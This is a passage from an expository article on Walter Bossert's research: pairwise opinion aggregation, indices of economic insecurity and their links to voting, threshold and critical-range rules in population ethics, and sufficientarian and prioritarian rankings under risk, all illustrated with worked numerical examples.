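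Both methods need only a tally of pairwise comparisons, not the voters' full rankings or a record of who made which comparison. In the example, x gets 6 points because three people put it above y and three put it above z, and y gets 7 because two put it above x and five put it above z.

In *Opinion Aggregation*, Barberà and Bossert (2023) built their theory on this kind of information. They define an opinion as an ordered pair of options, expressing that one is superior to the other in some sense. Opinions may come from voters or from other sources of comparative assessments, such as several tests of the same product. The paper characterizes versions of both the Borda rule and majority rule adapted to this setting. It therefore extends the eighteenth-century debate to problems without an electorate, but does not settle it.

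### Measuring economic insecurity

Bossert and Conchita D'Ambrosio, an economist at the University of Luxembourg, treat economic insecurity as a lack of confidence in one's ability to cope with future economic changes, and assume that this confidence depends on past experience. In *Measuring Economic Insecurity* (2013), they combined past gains and losses with current wealth, which serves as a buffer if something goes wrong. In outline, the index is

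insecurity = weighted past losses − weighted past gains − current wealth.

More recent changes in wealth carry more weight. Suppose a loss in the latest period has a weight of 1, a loss one period earlier has a weight of 1/2, and a gain in the latest period also has a weight of 1/2. Three people each have wealth of 10 today. The first has just lost 4 and scores 4 − 10 = −6. The second lost 4 one period earlier and scores 2 − 10 = −8. The third has just gained 4 and scores −2 − 10 = −12. Higher scores mean more insecurity, so the first person is the most insecure.

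This approach requires separate weights for gains and losses in every period. In *Economic insecurity and political preferences*, Bossert, Clark and colleagues (2022) considered these too many to choose sensibly. They derived a simpler index from six axioms, in which the weight of a change falls by the same factor for each year further back. Only that factor, the weight on losses and the weight on gains remain to be chosen, and in the main analysis they set these at 0.9, 1 and 15/16 respectively.

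Suppose someone's income over four years is 16, 4, 4 and 12. The loss of 12 happened two years before the latest change, so it counts as 12 × 0.9² = 9.72. The recent gain of 8 counts as 8 × 15/16 = 7.5. The person's insecurity score is the difference, 2.22, compared with 0 for someone whose income never changed. If the incomes are 4, 16, 16 and 8 instead, the score is about −1.1, because the large early gain slightly outweighs the recent loss.

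The newer index leaves out the current level of resources, which the 2013 index counted as a buffer against losses. Under one of its axioms, adding the same amount to every year's income doesn't change the result, so a rich person and a poor person who both lose 5,000 euros count as equally insecure. This lets researchers separate insecurity from low income, but it is hard to accept as a full account of insecurity, since the rich person can absorb the loss far more easily.

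### Insecurity and political preferences

Bossert and colleagues used the newer index to study voters. Their main data came from two long-running surveys that interview the same households every year, one in Britain with about 68,000 observations and one in Germany with about 231,000. For each non-retired person aged 18 to 65, they calculated insecurity from five years of household income, adjusted for household size. They then estimated how the probability of supporting each party varied with insecurity in the previous year. They controlled for income, home ownership, recent unemployment, age, education, family circumstances, region and year.

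A rise of one standard deviation in insecurity, roughly a typical difference between people, was associated with a higher probability of supporting any party, by 0.8 percentage points in Britain and 0.9 in Germany, about a third of the corresponding figure for income. The additional support went mainly to the right. Support was 1.1 points higher for both the Conservatives in Britain and the CDU/CSU in Germany, while support for Labour and the German Social Democrats hardly changed. In newer British data, from 2014 to 2018, the increase in Conservative support was about twice as large.

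They found similar patterns in two 2016 votes. Among 2,367 Americans, the same rise in insecurity was associated with about 2.1 points more support for Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100. Among 13,381 people in Britain, it was associated with a 1 percentage point higher probability of favouring exit from the European Union. The association with income was larger, with a rise of one standard deviation corresponding to a probability 6.6 percentage points lower.

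The index also fitted party support in the British and German surveys better than simpler measures, including income variance and a recent income drop of more than 25%. This is good evidence that the order and timing of gains and losses contain information that those measures leave out.

The design cannot establish that insecurity causes people to move to the right. Some unmeasured trait could make people both more prone to income losses and more conservative. When Bossert and colleagues controlled for each person's political preference two years earlier, the estimates for supporting any party fell by about half but remained statistically significant. When they compared each person only with the same person in other years, most of the estimates became insignificant. They attributed this to a lack of variation, since people rarely change parties. That may be right, but the findings still rest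 largely on differences between people.

The evidence on the two votes has further weaknesses. The British survey asked about EU membership between 2016 and 2018, so many of the answers came after the referendum. In the American data, the income reports behind each score typically covered about five months instead of several years. When the researchers kept only people with longer gaps between reports, the estimates were slightly smaller and no longer significant.

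Rising insecurity alone cannot explain the right's recent gains. By this index, insecurity in Germany was not notably higher after 2005 than before, and in Britain it stayed below its level of the late 1990s. But its association with support for the right was stronger after 2000 in both countries. The association was also stronger among younger people in Britain, though the researchers could not tell whether this reflects their age or their generation.

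## Thresholds and incomplete rankings: the work with Cato and Kamaga

A critical-level rule can rank any two populations, but the result may depend entirely on the critical level someone picks. In his later work on population, most of it with Susumu Cato of the University of Tokyo and Kohei Kamaga of Sophia University, Bossert studies incomplete rankings, which leave such comparisons undecided.

The idea goes back to 1992, when the philosopher John Broome objected that a single critical level is hard to identify and justify. According to *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025), Blackorby and Donaldson proposed an interval of levels in reply that year. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson developed the proposal into a formal theory in their 1996 paper on quasi-orderings, which are transitive rankings that may be incomplete.

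### A range of critical levels

The 1996 rule compares populations of the same size by their total utility. If the sizes differ, one population is better only if it does at least as well as the other at every critical level in a chosen range. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 2. At a critical level of 0, a thousand people with utility 1 score 1,000, and ten people with utility 10 score 100. At a critical level of 2, the thousand score −1,000 and the ten score 80. The rule does not rank the two populations because each scores higher at one end of the range.

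This is different from a tie. If the two populations were equally good, raising each of the ten people from 10 to 10.1 would make their population better than the other, but under the rule the pair stays unranked.

Many comparisons are still possible. A thousand people at 3 rank above ten people at 10 because they score higher at both ends of the range. The ten people at 10 rank above any group of up to a hundred people at 1. Adding one person at 3 to any population improves it, adding one at −1 makes it worse, and adding one at 1 does neither. Broome described a similar intuition that adding a person is often neutral, and at more than one level of wellbeing.

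### Comparison thresholds

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, reached incompleteness by another route. They kept a single critical level c but required a population to win by a margin, the comparison threshold. Population A is at least as good as population B if

Σ(u − c) over A − Σ(u − c) over B ≥ h(k),

where k is the difference in population size and h(k) is the threshold for that difference. (For some values of k, the rule may instead require the lead to exceed the threshold.) Populations of equal size need no margin, so h(0) = 0.

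With c = 1, the ten people at 10 score 90 and the thousand people at 1 score 0. If the threshold is 1 for each person of difference in population size, the ten would need a lead of 990. Their lead is only 90, so the pair is unranked, as it was under the range from 0 to 2.

The two rules always agree. Requiring one more unit for each extra person has the same effect as raising the critical level from 1 to 2 for the larger population and lowering it to 0 for the smaller one. Bossert and his co-authors proved that every rule based on a range is equivalent to one with a proportional threshold, where c is the middle of the range and the margin per person is half its width.

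Other thresholds give new rules. With c = 1 and a threshold of 50 for any difference in size, the ten people rank above the thousand because their lead of 90 exceeds the threshold.

Transitivity limits the choice of thresholds. Suppose the threshold were 1 for a difference of one person and 3 for a difference of two. A three-person population could lead a two-person population by 1, and the two-person population could lead a one-person population by 1. Both leads would meet the threshold, but the three-person population would lead the one-person population by only 2, short of the required 3. The threshold for a combined difference therefore cannot exceed the sum of the thresholds for its parts.

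Bossert and colleagues characterized the whole family with axioms that include existence independence, which the critical-level rules also satisfy. They then showed what separates the two main types of threshold:

- Proportional thresholds follow from requiring the ranking to stay the same when both populations are copied the same number of times. A constant threshold of 50 violates this. If two people lead one person by 30, the pair is unranked, but ten copies of each population give a lead of 300, which is enough.
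- Constant thresholds follow from requiring that adding someone at the critical level to the larger population never affects the comparison. A proportional threshold violates this because the newcomer leaves the lead unchanged but raises the margin needed.

The constant version handles small changes awkwardly. With c = 1 and a threshold of 50, adding one person at −40 lowers the score by only 41, so the rule does not count the change as worse. Adding two such people counts as worse because it lowers the score by 82. The proportional version counts even one such addition as worse.

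### Avoiding both conclusions

With a positive critical level, every rule in the family avoids the repugnant conclusion, as the critical-level formula does. To avoid the sadistic conclusion, the threshold must be at least as large as the absolute value of the critical level multiplied by the difference in population size.

A critical level of 1 with a margin of 1 per person meets this condition, so it avoids both conclusions. Under it, adding lives worth living also never makes an outcome rank as worse. With a constant threshold of 50, the sadistic conclusion returns once the difference in population size is large enough. Adding one person at −10 lowers the score by 11, while adding a hundred people at 0.1 lowers it by 90. The difference of 79 exceeds the threshold, so adding the bad life ranks higher.

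For critical levels of zero or below, the paper's condition for avoiding the repugnant conclusion is too weak. It wrongly counts a critical level of 0 with a constant threshold of 50 as avoiding the conclusion. Under that rule, 200 people at utility 1 rank above ten people at utility 10, because their total of 200 exceeds the other total of 100 by more than the threshold. A large enough population at any other positive utility would also rank above the ten. With a critical level of 0, the threshold must grow at least in proportion to the difference in population size.

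The positive result depends on the ranking being incomplete. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson essentially showed in 2005 that no complete ranking can avoid both conclusions if it compares populations of equal size by total utility and meets one further mild condition. Among related findings, Bossert and colleagues cite their own 2023 paper on variable-value principles, under which the value of an additional life can depend on population size.

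The incomplete rule avoids the conclusions by withholding judgment. Suppose ten people are at 10, and the choice is between adding one person at −10 and adding a hundred at 1. With a range from 0 to 2, the rule leaves the two additions unranked. It no longer prefers adding the terrible life, but it does not prefer adding the hundred lives worth living either, so it only partly answers a critic who thinks the second option is obviously better.

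### Bands, ranges and intervals

Philosophers had often treated two versions of the range rule as the same. Critical-band utilitarianism, the version by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, requires one population to be at least as good as the other at every level in the interval. Critical-range utilitarianism, which the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed under a different name, requires one population to be strictly better at every level.

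The two versions differ at the ends of the interval. Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 2, including both endpoints, and someone is added at exactly 2. The larger population ties with the smaller one at a critical level of 2 and is better at all lower levels. The band version therefore ranks it as better, but the range version leaves the pair unranked because of the tie. Bossert and colleagues proved that the two versions coincide only if the interval excludes both endpoints. They traced part of the confusion to the 1996 paper, which had used both formulations.

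They also explained why the critical set, the set of utilities at which adding a person leaves the two populations unranked, has to be an interval. Suppose it contained 0.5 and 1.5 but not 1. Adding someone at 1 would then make the outcome either at least as good as before or at most as good. If it were at least as good, adding someone at 1.5 would be too, since that person is better off, so 1.5 could not be in the set. If it were at most as good, the same reasoning would rule out 0.5. The interval is bounded if some lives are good enough that adding them makes the outcome at least as good, and others are bad enough that adding them makes it at most as good.

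Bossert, Cato and Kamaga prefer a neutral interval without its endpoints. They argue that if adding someone at a certain level is neutral, adding someone at a very close level should be neutral too. But by the same reasoning, if adding someone at a certain level is good, adding someone at a very slightly lower level should also be good, which would put the endpoints inside the neutral interval. The two principles cannot both hold, so the argument does not settle whether to include the endpoints, though the choice has little practical importance.

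### Deciding when populations are unranked

A more practical objection is that a government may have to choose between two unranked policies, and the theory then gives it no guidance. Bossert and his co-authors do not answer this directly in *Population ethics with thresholds*. They defend incompleteness on the grounds that people in one population may have no counterparts in the other, which makes direct comparison difficult. This suggests they prefer no answer to a falsely precise one. Their rules also rank any two populations of equal size, so the gaps affect only choices that change how many people live.

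The government could complete the ranking itself. Suzumura's extension theorem guarantees this is possible because the incomplete ranking is transitive. But under the 2005 result, any completion that meets that result's further condition implies the repugnant or the sadistic conclusion. An incomplete ranking therefore lets a theorist avoid both conclusions, but a government that wants a consistent policy for every case may still have to accept one.

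If a planner chooses arbitrarily each time, a series of switches between unranked options can end in a plan that is worse than the original. Under the range from 0 to 2, for example, the planner might intend to add a person at 1.5, switch to adding nobody, and then switch to adding a person at 0.5. A planner who switches only for a definite improvement avoids this, but the outcome then depends on which plan came first.

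Broome also complained that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because supposedly neutral additions can cancel gains and losses. Lowering the wellbeing of ten people from 10 to 5 clearly makes things worse. But if a hundred people at 1 are added at the same time, the new population has a higher value than the old one at a critical level of 0 (150 against 100) and a lower value at a level of 2 (−70 against 80). The two populations are therefore unranked, so the additions have neutralized a serious loss. Thornley's *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* sharpens older objections to both critical levels and critical ranges and adds new ones. Bossert's thresholds can shrink the unranked area, but the proportional ones that avoid the sadistic conclusion cannot shrink it by much.

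### The sufficiency threshold

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga also use "threshold" in an unrelated sense, for the level of wellbeing at which a person has enough. Sufficientarians such as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt hold that what matters morally is that everyone reaches this level, not that everyone has the same. The version that the three developed ranks outcomes first by people's total shortfall below the threshold, and uses wellbeing above it only to break ties.

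*Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2021; published in *Economic Theory* in 2023) combines this idea with critical levels. The sufficiency threshold determines who has priority, and the critical level determines when an additional person makes an outcome better or worse.

A critical level below the sufficiency threshold has perverse results. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the critical level is 2. By definition, adding a person at 2 leaves an outcome equally good, so ten people at 10 are as good as the same ten plus one person at 2, which has a total shortfall of 3. If the ten instead fall to 6 and the new person is created at 3, the total shortfall is only 2, so this outcome ranks higher than the original ten at 10. Creating someone who does not have enough would thus justify large losses for everyone else. This cannot happen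 if the critical level is at or above the threshold.

Setting the sufficiency threshold and the critical level at different values can also avoid both troublesome conclusions without leaving anything unranked. Suppose the threshold is 0 and the critical level is 2. Neither the ten people at 10 nor the thousand at 1 have any shortfall, so the two populations are ranked by their critical-level totals, and the ten people rank higher. Adding a hundred people at 1 creates no shortfall, while adding one person at −10 does, so adding the hundred is better. Bossert and colleagues confirm that a criterion from the sufficientarian paper avoids both conclusions, and say that it is discontinuous.

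That discontinuity is a serious drawback. Ten people at 10 and one at −0.01 have a tiny shortfall, whereas eleven people at 0 have none. The rule therefore prefers eleven lives that are neither worth living nor worth avoiding to ten excellent lives and one that is very slightly bad.

### Prioritarianism and sufficientarianism under risk

These rankings compare known outcomes, but most policies have uncertain results. *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) examines how to rank risky policies when the population is fixed. Matthew Adler, the lead author, is a legal scholar at Duke University who has long defended prioritarianism, the view that a gain in wellbeing matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

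An ex post ("after the fact") approach evaluates the distribution of wellbeing in each possible outcome, then averages these values, weighted by probability. An ex ante ("before the fact") approach calculates each person's expected wellbeing, then combines the results.

Suppose one policy gives everyone a utility of 6 for certain, and another gives everyone either 16 or 0 with equal probability. The risky policy gives each person a higher expected utility, 8 instead of 6. An ex post prioritarian who values each person's outcome at the square root of their utility scores the safe policy at about 2.45 per person and the risky one at 2, and so ranks the safe one higher.

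Ex post sufficientarianism can be far more cautious. If the sufficiency threshold is 5, it ranks giving everyone 5 for certain above a policy that gives everyone 100 but has a one-in-a-million chance of giving everyone 4, because reducing even a tiny expected shortfall has absolute priority. Adler and colleagues present this concern with improbable shortfalls as a distinctive feature of the approach. The approach is hard to accept as a guide to policy. Almost every real policy risks leaving some people below the threshold, and exact ties in expected shortfall would be rare, so wellbeing above the threshold would almost never matter.

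Both approaches satisfy an axiom close to Bossert's earlier independence condition. The axiom requires that the ranking of two policies not depend on people who face the same prospects under both. Adding standard requirements leads to ex post prioritarianism.

The sufficientarian version has to give up some of these requirements. Absolute priority below the threshold cannot be combined with both the requirement that benefiting someone without making anyone else worse off is always an improvement and the requirement that society ranks risky policies by the expected value of a single measure of welfare. A single number cannot both put shortfalls first in every case and reflect every difference in wellbeing above the threshold. Sufficientarians can restore the single measure by ignoring wellbeing above the threshold, but then making someone already above it better off is no longer an improvement.

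Marc Fleurbaey had proposed a different ex post approach that respects people's expected wellbeing whenever everyone faces the same risk, but it requires giving up the independence axiom. Suppose Ann and Bob each have an equal chance of wellbeing of 2 or 0. In the first case, they always get the same result, and in the second, one gets 2 whenever the other gets 0. The prioritarian version of Fleurbaey's rule ranks the first case higher because it avoids inequality. Ex post prioritarianism ranks the two cases as equally good.

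Adler and colleagues defend their verdict by pointing out that neither Ann's nor Bob's prospects differ between the cases. Someone who cares about inequality in the final outcome could reply that looking only at individual prospects ignores that inequality. The paper concedes that independence is "not without its problems" when choices involve risk.

Uncertainty about how many people will live raises a further problem. Adler and colleagues suggest that extending Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's independence axioms to risky policies might help, but they leave this to future work.
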